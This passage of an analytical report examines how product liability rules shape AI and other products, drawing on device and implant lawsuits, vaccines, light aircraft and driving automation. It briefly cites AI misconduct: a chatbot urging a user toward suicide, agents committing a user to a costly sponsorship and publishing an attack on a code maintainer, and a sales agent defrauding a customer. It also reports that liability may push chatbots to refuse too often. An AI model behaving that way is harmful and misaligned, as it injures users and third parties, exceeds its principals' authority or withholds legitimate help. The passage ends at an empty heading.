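A company that makes a scan reader and a dictation program can discontinue one without affecting the other. A general-purpose model uses the same internal components for all its tasks, so a guardrail against one use may make the model worse at others. In testimony to the Canadian Parliament published by openparliament.ca, a witness said a model that helps with drug discovery could also help someone develop dangerous compounds. A model that refused to discuss toxic molecules would be less useful for both. The example shows that good and bad uses overlap, but not how much useful work a guardrail would prevent.

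That cost can outweigh the liability. In the example with three uses, a company that pays for all harm makes $9.5 million a year from A and B and loses $1.5 million on C. If blocking C cut the profit from A and B by more than $1.5 million, or about a sixth, the company would do better to keep C and pay for its harm. Keeping C would also be better for society, so the law would have worked as intended.

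A guardrail can also create legal risk. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* describes a "perfection tax" on safety measures. A filter against harmful content is meant to stop all of it, so the product fails to do what its maker intended whenever something gets through. Under the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American product liability law, that failure can count as a malfunction and lead to strict liability, however carefully the company designed the filter. A company without a filter has no such malfunction, although a plaintiff could still argue that leaving it out was a design defect.

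A company can still offer a narrow product. Limiting a model to one use, as with the clinic's appointment assistant, is much easier than blocking one use while allowing all the others. The difficulty of removing uses therefore gives companies that already sell a general assistant a reason to keep it general, but gives a new company much less reason to start with one.

### The three uses as a general assistant

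Suppose strict liability applies, but the company pays for only 20% of the harm from C if it calls the product a general assistant. Users and other victims bear the rest. C still earns $4 million a year and does $9 million of harm, which falls to $4.5 million if the company spends $1 million on care. The table gives the company's yearly profit from C in millions of dollars.

| Share of C's harm the company pays | Profit with care | Profit without care | Most profitable choice |
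|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1.5 | −5 | Drop C |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.5 | Keep C, with care |
| 20% | 2.1 | 2.2 | Keep C, without care |

If the company pays 20% of the harm, it keeps C and earns slightly more by taking no care, because $1 million of precautions saves it only $0.9 million in damages. As before, it drops C only if it pays more than two-thirds of the harm, but it has a reason to take care with C if it pays more than about 22%.

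If the 20% share applied to all three uses, the company would take no care with any of them and would make $16.4 million a year, compared with $9.5 million from selling A and B as named products under full liability. But the three uses would do $18 million of harm, of which the company would pay $3.6 million. Subtracting the other $14.4 million from the company's earnings leaves a total benefit to everyone of $2 million, compared with $9.5 million from the narrower products.

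The result depends on the label alone reducing the company's share from 100% to 20%. Weak enforcement would also keep C on the market, but if it protected a product sold only for C equally well, the company would have no legal reason to prefer a general assistant. The 20% figure is invented, and no court has announced that it would assign a company a smaller share because its product is general.

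The example also assumes that customers do not react. If users bore most of the harm and knew it, they would pay less for the assistant, and C might no longer earn $4 million. But they may not know it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that highly educated users frequently ignored AI disclaimers or took them as a sign of transparency.

Under negligence, the company takes care and keeps C, whatever it calls the product. The example therefore fits a strict liability rule with a gap for general products better than American law today. Generality would still matter under negligence if a court decided that the company could not have foreseen C and so had no duty of care. The company would then spend nothing on care and make the full $4 million.

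### Who should pay when an expert relies on a wrong answer

In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) model mathematically what happens when responsibility passes to a professional. An expert chooses between a safe option and a risky one, as a doctor might choose between an established drug and an operation. The risky option benefits the expert, but in bad circumstances it harms the patient by more than that benefit and damages the expert's reputation.

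Before choosing, the expert can buy advice from an AI system. The advice is correct unless the system hallucinates, meaning it gives a confident answer based on false information. In that case, the advice is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay to check the advice, which exposes some but not all hallucinations. The developer can spend money to make the system more reliable, but the expert cannot see how much it has spent.

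If the expert is liable, the expert checks the system's advice whenever checking is worthwhile for society as a whole, and takes the risky option only when its benefits justify the danger. But the developer then spends nothing on reliability, because it owes no damages and cannot charge more for an improvement that customers cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests in reliability, but the expert may follow the advice unchecked because the developer will pay for any harm. An expert with a lot of reputation to lose may instead check too much or avoid the system altogether.

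De Chiara and colleagues find that expert liability can be better overall than developer liability only if it leads the expert to check the AI's advice, and only if the technology is good enough to use but not so good that checking is unnecessary. Once the technology is reliable enough, developer liability is always better. In their numerical illustration, the risky option earns the expert 4 and causes 20 in harm in bad circumstances, which occur 30% of the time. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. With these figures, the model's formulas imply that a liable expert checks favourable advice if the system is reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time, while an expert who is not liable never checks. Expert liability is better overall up to about 65% reliability, and developer liability is better above that.

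The model has one AI system and one decision, so it cannot predict how many uses a company will offer. But it supports the concern about care, since a developer that leaves liability with the professional has no reason to improve its product. This result holds only if customers cannot see how reliable the system is. If they could, holding the professional liable would give the best possible outcome, because the developer could charge more for a better system. Reliability is easier to see in a system with one task and known right answers, so leaving liability with the user is probably more harmful when the product is general.

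A company may also choose to accept liability. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over material its AI generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract users and commit the developer to preventing infringement. A company may therefore sell more of a broad product to some buyers by accepting liability than by disclaiming it.

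### Why a general product may attract more claims

Critics of the broadening argument can reply that companies may also be liable for foreseeable misuse. Chatbot companies know that people ask for medical, legal and emotional advice, so they would struggle to call such requests unforeseeable. In the *Garcia* case, the duty of care depended on whether the defendants' conduct foreseeably created a risk, and the court found that the mother had sufficiently alleged that it did (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). The app's wide range of characters, from fictional queens to a supposed therapist, did not defeat her claim.

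Whether a failure was foreseeable depends largely on how precisely a court describes it. It was easy to predict that a language model would invent cases, though nobody could have predicted the particular ones ChatGPT invented in *Mata*. Yao accepts that failures can be foreseeable as a class and that this helps to establish a duty of care, but thinks it leaves open how to divide fault between the developer and the user. A California law, AB 316, also prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

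Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, reports that judges increasingly examine each software feature separately for what it does and whether its design predictably shapes users' behaviour. If that is right, calling a product a "general assistant" gives a company very little protection, because a court will examine the feature that caused the harm much as it would if the company had sold it separately.

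Broader systems also increase the range of people who might sue. Wang and colleagues note that general-purpose models have led to defamation claims and to copyright claims over their output, both of which task-specific systems largely avoided. Yao's other examples include an agent that committed its user to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship at Davos and another that published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The maker of a scan reader has little reason to fear claims like these.

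A company that pays for 20% of the harm from ten equally harmful uses pays as much as one that pays for all the harm from two, but it has the earnings from ten uses, so breadth can be profitable despite more claims. It becomes unprofitable if the additional uses bring in less than they cost in damages and legal fees, or if one very large judgment threatens the whole business.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

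A single model can serve many customers, so companies have a good commercial reason to build a general product under almost any liability rule. The breadth of today's chatbots therefore doesn't show that liability made them broad. Changes that companies make after a lawsuit or a new law would be better evidence. If legal risk narrows systems, a company would remove the function that did the harm. If it broadens them, the company would keep the function but stop naming it as a purpose, for example by deleting the word "diagnosis" from its advertising while the chatbot still interprets symptoms.

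Researchers could test the assumed 20% directly with court records. They would need to find pairs of cases in which a named-purpose product and a general one did similar harm, then compare how often judges dismissed the claims and how much of their losses the victims recovered. Confidential settlements would hide many of the amounts. Insurance prices could also help, if insurers charged less to cover a function inside a general assistant than to cover the same function in a separate product.

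The new EU directive allows another comparison, between Europe and the United States, because it prevents companies from excluding liability to injured people by contract and lets victims claim in full from the maker of a defective component. If disclaimers and the American component rule keep AI products broad, companies should offer fewer uses in Europe than in the United States once national laws implementing the directive are in force. If they offer the same general assistant in both places, those protections were probably not the main reason for its breadth. However, a company might withdraw a use in Europe to comply with the AI Act instead. A company that kept the same uses everywhere but added tests and warnings would support neither view.

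## The argument that liability changes caution more than scope, and the record of earlier products

According to the third position, companies mostly respond to legal risk by taking more care, while customers and competitors determine how many uses a system has. A company that fears lawsuits can test for longer, launch later, warn users more clearly and watch for problems after release, all without removing any of its product's uses.

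The company in the three-use example behaves like this under negligence, taking care and keeping all three uses. Real companies may behave differently, and decades of records from older industries help show whether they do.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, gives the fullest support for this position in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The article defends negligence as the main liability rule for developers of general-purpose models, and Ramakrishnan considers it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to them today. It argues that negligence gives developers good reasons to take care without pushing them to withdraw useful functions, whereas strict liability would make them withdraw too many. Ramakrishnan therefore supports this position only where negligence is the rule, and even there accepts that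 liability has some effect on what companies offer.

Misuse provides the clearest examples. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a stranger's crypto wallet. If developers were strictly liable for all misuse, the model's developer would have to pay for the theft, even though the model had only taught a useful skill. A general-purpose model has so many possible misuses that its developer cannot foresee them all or easily insure against them. Under negligence, judges can limit a company's duty where they think liability would do more harm than good. American courts have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences.

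Ramakrishnan also considers how freely a chatbot should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, the developer will make the chatbot refuse too often. If it must pay only when giving the answer was unjustified, its interest matches the public's. The liability rule can also influence which customers a company serves. Selling a chatbot to the public carries more legal risk than selling an equally profitable service to businesses, because some members of the public have mental health problems. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule reduces this distortion in the choice of customers but does not remove it.

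Shavell and Weil answer the concern about lost benefits by saying that governments can subsidise activities that help people who don't pay for them. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy does not affect the decision about a particular function. In the example with three uses, a general grant of $2 million a year would not lead the company to offer use C, because it would receive the money either way. A grant of $2 million for offering C would turn C's loss of $1.5 million into a profit of $0.5 million. But a legislature would have to design such a grant for each valuable use of a general-purpose model, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any will.

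Ramakrishnan would make carelessness easier to prove by letting a jury infer it from a plain malfunction alone, such as a chatbot urging a user to commit suicide. The developer could still defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care. Lawsuits already focus on evidence of such care. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly. In the cases Ramakrishnan reviewed, the developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. A company that expects to have this argument in court has a reason to spend more on testing, though court filings cannot show whether it does.

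Under negligence law, companies also usually have no duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional losses, so a careless developer might owe nothing when its AI sales agent defrauds a customer. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty where the model's conduct would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. Until they do, developers have little legal reason to take more care to prevent such losses.

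Part of the article counts against the third position. Ramakrishnan rejects Weil's view that courts in negligence cases will not question the decision to build a system. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court described a drug company's duty of care as ranging from warning patients to taking the drug off the market. A jury could similarly find a developer careless for releasing a model with a dangerous tendency that nobody knew how to remove. If courts follow this reasoning, negligence law will affect the scope of the systems developers build as well as the care they take.

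### Care when a disaster would bankrupt the company

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence also encourages more care than strict liability when a company could not pay for the worst harm it might do. In one illustration, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that could cause $200 billion of harm, and can choose between three safety programmes. The costs and probabilities below are Ramakrishnan's, and the last two columns are calculated from them. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

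| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected loss of assets | Total cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 50 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 25 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 5 | 205 |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme because a disaster would bankrupt it under either programme. Under negligence, if a court accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would pay $50 million for it and owe nothing after a disaster. This is cheaper than the basic programme, which would cost $60 million in total.

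These figures do not support Ramakrishnan's view that negligence would encourage the comprehensive programme too. That programme costs $200 million, twice what the developer expects to lose if it takes no precautions. Society would gain from it, since moving from the advanced to the comprehensive programme prevents $800 million of expected harm for an extra $150 million. But if a court demanded the comprehensive programme, the developer would do better to buy the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Negligence therefore produces more care in this example only if the developer can afford the required standard.

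Legal risk can also discourage a company from looking for problems. Test results may show that the company was careful, but they may also show that it knew about a danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan points out that regulators require makers of cars and chemicals to test and report, while AI developers face no comparable requirements.

Fear of liability could also lead developers to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, even though this is the riskier kind of release. Once the weights are public, anyone can run a copy, and the victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. A developer that runs the model on its own computers keeps records that could help them. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law also needs regulators who check developers' work in advance.

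*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for frontier AI, notes that empirical studies have sometimes found that greater liability has little or no effect on product safety. The third position could therefore be right that companies keep the same uses for their products but wrong that they take more care.

### Research spending and liability costs

W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American companies in the 1980s. Companies with higher liability insurance costs generally spent more on research relative to their size, but research spending fell when liability costs were very high. A likely reason is that companies facing moderate costs can save money by finding safer designs, while very high costs make a product not worth developing.

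The comparison does not prove that liability caused the extra research, because companies that develop unfamiliar products may need both more research and more insurance. It also does not show what the research was for. A company might spend the money making a machine safer, adding functions to it or replacing it with a simpler one.

### What sued makers of medical devices did

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), the economists Alberto Galasso of the University of Toronto and Hong Luo of Harvard studied how 45 leading medical device companies responded to lawsuits from 1995 to 2020. They recorded whether each company applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new device in each narrow product category each year. They compared years in which a company faced major litigation over that category with years in which it did not, allowing for general changes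 over time. The lawsuits formed 37 large groups, with 215,483 individual cases against 16 of the companies.

In categories that attracted litigation, a company had a 37% chance of applying for at least one new device in a year without active lawsuits. During litigation the chance fell by 13 to 16 percentage points, a drop of about 40%. Lawsuits typically lasted about seven years, and companies returned to their earlier rate of new products around the second year after the lawsuits ended. The chance also fell by about 6 percentage points for competitors that sold the same kind of device but faced no lawsuits.

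Galasso and Luo found that sued companies introduced no fewer products in other categories, even closely related ones, and that their patenting did not slow. They also found no sign that these companies left the category where they had been sued. This is close to what the third position predicts, since companies delayed new devices but stayed in the market.

The delay occurs because injured patients' lawyers may use a redesign made during a lawsuit as evidence that the old device was defective. Lawyers therefore advise companies to think carefully before changing a product while a case is open. This legal caution can postpone an improvement that would protect patients.

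Something else, such as bad publicity, might have caused both the lawsuits and the drop in new products. Galasso and Luo tested this with two changes that affected the likelihood of a lawsuit. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let makers of some devices report accidents to a non-public database, which lawyers could not search for possible cases. In 2008, the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* shielded devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review from many claims under state law. Both tests again linked litigation to fewer new products. However, they estimated drops of 1.1 to 3.5 in a probability that cannot fall by more than 1, so they support the direction of the effect but not its size.

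After 2008, lawsuits were no longer linked to fewer new products for devices that had passed the strictest review. Galasso and Luo suggest that the remaining lawsuits were mostly about manufacturing faults, which a company can fix without changing the design. This implies that design lawsuits affect new products more than other lawsuits do. Complaints about AI are usually about design, so they may resemble the cases before 2008.

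The devices also seem to have become safer. The share of accident reports involving death or injury was 21 percentage points lower for devices introduced during litigation than for earlier devices, and 47 points lower for those introduced afterward. Companies were also slightly more likely to patent safety improvements while lawsuits were active. But Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device, and the accident figures would look better if doctors had stopped using such devices on their sickest patients.

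The study counts each FDA application once, whether the device is for one operation or a dozen. It therefore measures how many new devices companies introduced, and partly how safe they were, but it cannot show whether lawsuits led companies to offer a device for fewer uses.

### The suppliers that stopped selling to implant makers

Lawsuits did more damage when they reached companies that sold materials for many purposes. In the 1980s, an American company called Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint, which contained about five cents' worth of a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. Surgeons liked the implant at first but later found that it could break apart and damage the surrounding bone. Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, and its patients filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which could afford to pay. DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from the implants. It won every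 case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

DuPont had relied on the kind of protection that, according to the second position, makes general products attractive. It had told customers that its materials were not made for medical use and that implant makers must rely on their own medical judgment. The law on component suppliers also favored it. DuPont still had to pay to defend itself, and after the lawsuits it changed its policy. It refused to supply materials for permanent implants, which stay in the body for more than 30 days, but continued to sell materials for other medical devices. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants, stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared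 lawsuits.

These suppliers narrowed the scope of a general-purpose product by refusing one group of customers. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, explain the decision with a simple model. Suppose the most that each implant maker would pay for a unit of material is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the supplier expects a legal cost of *l* per unit. At a price *p*, a share *1 − p* of implant makers buy the material. The supplier's profit from them is *(p − l)(1 − p)*, which is highest when *p = (1 + l)/2*. As legal costs rise, the supplier raises its price and fewer implant makers buy. Once *l* reaches 1, the supplier can't make a profit at any price implant makers would accept, so it stops selling to them.

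The supplier's sales to other industries do not change, so it has nearly as much reason as before to develop new polymers. The model therefore predicts fewer new implants but no fall in new polymers.

To test this, Galasso and Luo examined 46,645 medical device patents applied for between 1985 and 1995, which the US patent office had sorted into 2,696 subclasses. They counted a subclass as an implant subclass if at least 80% of its patents concerned implants. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those products could have discouraged inventors directly.

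Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how two groups change over the same period. Without the suppliers' legal risk, implant patenting should have changed after 1990 by the same amount as patenting in other medical devices. The shortfall is the estimated effect of that risk. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths, and they had done so from 1985 to 1989.

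After 1990, each implant subclass received on average 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 the comparison implied, a shortfall of 36%. The gap widened as more suppliers left, to almost 0.9 patents a year by 1995. Galasso and Luo estimate that companies moving their inventors to other devices accounts for at most 17% of the effect. Applications to the FDA for implants in the riskiest class of devices fell by about half relative to other devices in that class.

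The loss of suppliers seems to have been an important cause of the fall in American implant patenting, though not necessarily the only one. Patenting might also have fallen because patients became afraid of implants or because implant makers feared being sued themselves. But foreign makers that sold in the United States faced the same patients and courts, while finding it easier to buy materials from suppliers outside the country, and American patenting fell sharply even compared with theirs. Hospital records also showed no significant drop in implant operations relative to other procedures.

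Patenting in the affected polymers did not fall, even at DuPont. The published version, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022), also reports a large fall in implant innovation and no significant effect on polymers.

Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers of implant materials and parts if they take no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and what they supply is not defective. Four or five years later, implant patenting had recovered relative to patenting of other devices. It did not rise above its old level, which suggests that the earlier inventions were lost rather than postponed. Galasso and Luo treat the recovery as only suggestive evidence that the law worked, because implant makers had also found new suppliers and promised to cover suppliers' legal costs.

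The Act's main addition to existing law was a way to have a case dismissed early, before the costs built up. When a function earns a company little, the expense of being sued can matter more than the likely verdict, so a developer may withdraw the function even if it expects to win in court.

Galasso and Luo suggest that AI could follow the same course, because small companies may build risky products on a large supplier's general-purpose technology and go bankrupt when something goes wrong. A model developer might then refuse to serve medical start-ups while selling the same model to everyone else. But implants brought polymer suppliers only about 0.005% of what they earned in other industries, and a developer with many medical customers would lose far more by leaving that market. DuPont could also turn away implant makers without changing its polymer, whereas blocking medical questions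 may make a general-purpose model worse at other tasks.

The suppliers' sales policies are better evidence about scope than the patent figures, because the policies show companies removing a use from a general-purpose product. The patent figures show that implant makers invented less, but not whether a new pacemaker or heart valve had fewer functions than an old one.

### Vaccines and light aircraft

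Several American companies stopped making vaccines in the 1970s and 1980s, probably because they earned too little from them to justify the legal risk, according to Galasso and Luo. In 1986, Congress limited vaccine makers' liability and set up a fund to compensate injured people without requiring proof of fault. Ramakrishnan cites research crediting this law with reviving the market for vaccines, and uses them to warn that liability can drive out products worth far more to the public than to their makers.

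The case of light aircraft is more disputed. American manufacturers delivered about 18,000 small private and business aircraft in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna, one of the largest, stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986 but continued to build business jets. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits, many of them over planes that had been flying for decades. Sceptics pointed to recession, fuel prices, changes in tax law and competition from long-lasting used aircraft.

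The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 protected makers of small aircraft from most lawsuits over planes more than 18 years old. Cessna then resumed production of piston-engined planes, as it had said it would if Congress changed the law, which is good evidence that liability had influenced its decision to stop. Deliveries across the industry also rose, but they remained far below the level of the late 1970s, so lawsuits cannot explain the whole decline. The economy was also growing strongly, so it is hard to say how much of the recovery was due to the Act.

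Cessna's decision resembles that of the company in the three-use example, which drops use C and keeps A and B. But the planes Cessna dropped were separate products, so it could stop making them without altering its jets. When it resumed production, it brought back updated versions of earlier models for much the same mix of flight training and private travel. The threat of lawsuits affected whether Cessna sold these planes, but there is little sign that it changed what they were for.

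## Driving automation: who answers for a crash, and how widely the system may drive

Cars allow a closer comparison than aircraft, because several companies sell systems that do the same job but leave different people responsible for a crash. The scope of a driving system depends mainly on its *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. If companies build narrowly when they are liable and broadly when someone else is, a company that is responsible for the driving should choose a small domain, and one that leaves responsibility with the driver should offer its system almost everywhere.

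### Three ways to divide responsibility

In March 2022, Mercedes-Benz said it would accept legal responsibility if a fault in Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, caused a crash. No carmaker had done so before, according to *Mercedes to be Responsible for Crashes Involving Drive Pilot System* (Hope, 2022). A Level 3 car drives itself but may prompt the driver to take over, so drivers could look away from the road while Drive Pilot was on. At first it worked only on German motorways that Mercedes had mapped, in daylight and clear weather, at up to about 60 km/h (just under 40 mph).

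Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT*, written before the system's launch, explains how the company planned to enforce such limits. The car checks its satellite position against landmarks on a detailed map, and the driver cannot switch the system on outside the permitted routes. The system needs clear lane markings and moderate to heavy traffic, so there is normally a car ahead to follow. It does not operate in tunnels, at toll booths, through roadworks or in heavy rain. When these conditions are no longer met, it asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it stops the car, turns on the hazard lights and calls for help.

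Drive Pilot is narrow largely because it does not rely on the driver to deal with sudden danger. A driver answering email cannot swerve around a fallen box in time, so Mercedes had to limit the system to situations it could handle alone.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, works on city streets as well as motorways. Tesla can offer it on roads where it sometimes makes mistakes because the driver is there to correct them. When the system does make a mistake, the company can argue that the driver should have stepped in.

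Waymo runs Level 4 taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Passengers do none of the driving, so if a taxi causes a crash, the injured person will look to Waymo for compensation. Waymo keeps enlarging the mapped areas where its taxis drive. It opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020 and has since added San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities.

| | Drive Pilot | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Waymo |
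|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Human's job | Take over when asked | Watch constantly | None |
| Who answers for the system's mistakes | Mercedes, with exceptions | Mainly the driver | Waymo |
| Where it drives | Mapped motorways, at limited speed and in good conditions | Most roads | Mapped areas of certain cities |

The two companies that take responsibility for the driving limit where their systems can drive, as both predictions would suggest, but engineering constraints alone could produce the same pattern. A human supervisor makes up for a system's weaknesses, so a company that removes the supervisor must either fix those weaknesses or avoid the roads where they matter. Waymo has also accepted responsibility and still added driving settings as its technology improved.

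Mercedes's promise was also limited. It covered crashes caused by a fault in the system, and product liability law already makes manufacturers pay for many of those. It did not cover drivers who breached their own duty of care, for example by ignoring a request to take over.

The promise also did not replace German traffic law. Under rules Germany adopted in 2017, a driver who fails to stay alert or take over when necessary is liable for the resulting harm (Bertolini and Riccaboni, 2020, *Grounding the case for a European approach*). If the driver did nothing wrong, the car's owner must pay, and can then sue the manufacturer over a defect. Analysts at S&P Global write that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above, but a law journal article quoted in Claims Journal's *Carmakers Push Toward ‘Eyes-Off’ Driving, Raising Questions of Safety, Liability* describes the position as unclear.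 Drive Pilot is an imperfect test of Shavell's theory because Mercedes, though it accepted more responsibility than Tesla, did not agree to pay for all the harm its system might do.

### The retreat from Level 3

Mercedes slowly widened the conditions in which Drive Pilot could operate. In June 2023, California's motor vehicle agency (California DMV, 2023) allowed Mercedes to sell it for use on highways in five regions of the state and on the interstate to Nevada. It could operate only in daylight and at up to 40 mph, and the permit excluded city streets, construction zones, heavy rain and heavy fog. Mercedes also had to show that it had $5 million of insurance or an equivalent bond. In Germany, Drive Pilot's top speed later rose to 95 km/h (59 mph). BMW offered a similar system, Personal Pilot L3, in its 7 Series.

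Neither Mercedes's Drive Pilot nor BMW's Personal Pilot L3 sold well. S&P Global puts the price of this kind of equipment at €6,000 to €7,000, and the feature often switched itself off in unsuitable conditions. In early 2026, Mercedes left its system out of the revised S-Class, its flagship saloon. BMW decided the same year to drop its system from the revised 7 Series. The carmaker Stellantis had already shelved its Level 3 system, AutoDrive, in 2025.

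Mercedes and BMW replaced these systems with Level 2 systems that work in more places. Mercedes's MB.Drive Assist Pro can steer through heavy city traffic, change lanes and follow a route, but the driver remains responsible throughout. Drive Pilot had been available in only two American states, but Mercedes planned to launch the new system nationwide, according to WardsAuto. BMW's replacement allows hands-free motorway driving at up to 130 km/h (81 mph), changes lanes when the driver confirms with a glance, and recognises traffic lights in towns. S&P Global reports that it costs a fraction of what Personal Pilot L3 did.

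So the new systems have a broader scope than the old ones but less autonomy. The old systems let drivers look away from the road in motorway traffic jams, while the new ones require them to watch it at all times but help on many more journeys.

### Liability, cost and regulation

The companies mostly gave reasons other than liability for the retreat, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that companies prefer broad systems when someone else is responsible. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that there was too little demand to make Level 3 profitable. Stellantis cited high costs, the difficulty of testing and a lack of interest from customers. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had reassessed American regulation and the system's value to buyers. heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* reports that few buyers would pay several thousand euros for a system that stopped at 95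 km/h and could hand back control within seconds.

The costs are large enough to make these explanations believable. In a McKinsey industry survey cited by Claims Journal, a Level 3 system for highways cost up to $1.5 billion to develop, about twice as much as a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. At $7,000 a car, a company would need more than 100,000 buyers to recover the extra $750 million, even if the sensors and computers cost nothing. Paul Thomas, who runs parts supplier Bosch's North American business, said, "We don't know if Level 3 ever makes financial sense."

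Carmakers would have little reason to say publicly that they feared lawsuits, and their development costs may partly reflect legal risk. A Level 3 car needs backup steering, braking and power because nobody is ready to take over at once if something fails, and the new Mercedes system lacks the full set. A company that expects to pay for crashes has an extra reason to install these backups and test them thoroughly. But safety would require most of this spending even if the law made drivers liable for everything, since a driver who is looking away cannot compensate for failed brakes.

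Regulation explains some of the limits too. Drive Pilot's original top speed matched the 60 km/h limit in UN Regulation 157, the international standard for these systems. The standard now allows speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes, but each country must write the change into its own law. By April 2026 only a few had done so, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that leave the driver responsible. S&P Global finds that companies can introduce these systems widely once they have approval.

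The UN limit cannot fully explain Drive Pilot's low top speed. The system reached only 95 km/h in Germany, where the rules allowed up to 130. In California, which does not apply the UN standard, it still drove at no more than 40 mph. California asks each manufacturer to identify the conditions its system can handle, so the limits in the permit probably reflect what Mercedes proposed as well as what officials would accept. Liability may have made Mercedes cautious, but its system may also not yet have been able to drive safely at higher speeds.

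A company that leaves responsibility with the driver may reach more countries sooner, because authorities can more easily approve a system that a human supervises. Even so, when Mercedes introduced its supervised system MB.Drive Assist Pro in the S-Class, only China had approved it, and European customers had to wait for changes in the law.

Other carmakers' plans also suggest that liability was not decisive. Ford intends to offer "eyes-off" driving, another name for Level 3, on affordable electric cars from 2028. General Motors has announced a system for the same year, and Honda also plans one. Mercedes wants to return with a Level 3 system that works at up to 81 mph. These companies expect to face much the same legal risk as before, but S&P Global thinks cheaper sensors, faster computers and better AI will make the next systems easier to sell. Joel Johnson, a strategist who has worked with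 General Motors, told Reuters that carmakers' only reasons to offer such systems are to compete with Waymo or to charge customers more.

If Ford or General Motors sells a Level 3 system that works at full motorway speed in most weather, it will be accepting more responsibility and offering a broader system than Drive Pilot. If they solve the technical problems and still cancel their plans, liability will be a better explanation for the decision. So far, liability seems to have added to the cost of an expensive product that too few people wanted.

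### How liability rules select a technology

Bertolini and Riccaboni argue that liability rules influence which kind of automated car succeeds. They distinguish cars whose automation the user can switch on and off from cars with no human controls. Both kinds might eventually drive anywhere, so they differ in the human's role rather than in where they can drive.

The argument starts from the difficulty of dividing blame after a crash. Let *U* be the share of the harm for which the user is really responsible, perhaps for turning on the system in fog or ignoring a request to take over. *M* is the manufacturer's share, and *I* is the share of whoever runs the road or its data services. The user may have to pay the victim for all of the harm first, then go to court to recover the other shares. If *E* is the proportion of those shares that the user cannot recover, the user's expected cost is *U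 + E(M + I)*.

Suppose that *U* is 20%, *M* is 70% and *I* is 10%. In a perfect legal system, *E* is 0 and the user pays for 20% of the harm. If lawsuits recover only half of what the others owe, the user pays for 60%. If suing a carmaker is never worth the trouble, the user pays for all the harm, including harm caused by the car's errors. Bertolini and Riccaboni conclude that this risk discourages people from buying partly automated cars until the cars drive much better than an average human.

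They would prefer to make one party pay the victim in every case, regardless of fault. If that party were the owner, buyers would want to decide when to use the automation and how much risk to take, which favours cars that let the driver switch it on and off. If it were the manufacturer, the company would have to pay even for the driver's errors, so it would want to keep humans out of the driving altogether, or involve them only where safety strictly required it.

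The second prediction suggests why Level 3 is an awkward product. The manufacturer takes on responsibility for the driving but still needs a human to take over. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, points out that the car must recognise the need for help, warn the driver and keep driving for at least six seconds, and probably much longer. Smith thinks it makes more sense to offer Level 4 in a useful range of conditions. Carmakers have moved away from Level 3 towards both less and more automation. Mercedes now sells a supervised system and is testing a driverless S-Class taxi in Abu Dhabi, while Tesla has skipped Level 3 and started a small robotaxi service.

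But no country applied the rule that Bertolini and Riccaboni describe to these companies, and the two have no data on carmakers' decisions. Their argument is also more about autonomy than scope. A manufacturer that removed the human driver might at first have to limit its system to fewer roads, as Waymo did, while one that kept the driver could let its system run on nearly all roads.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

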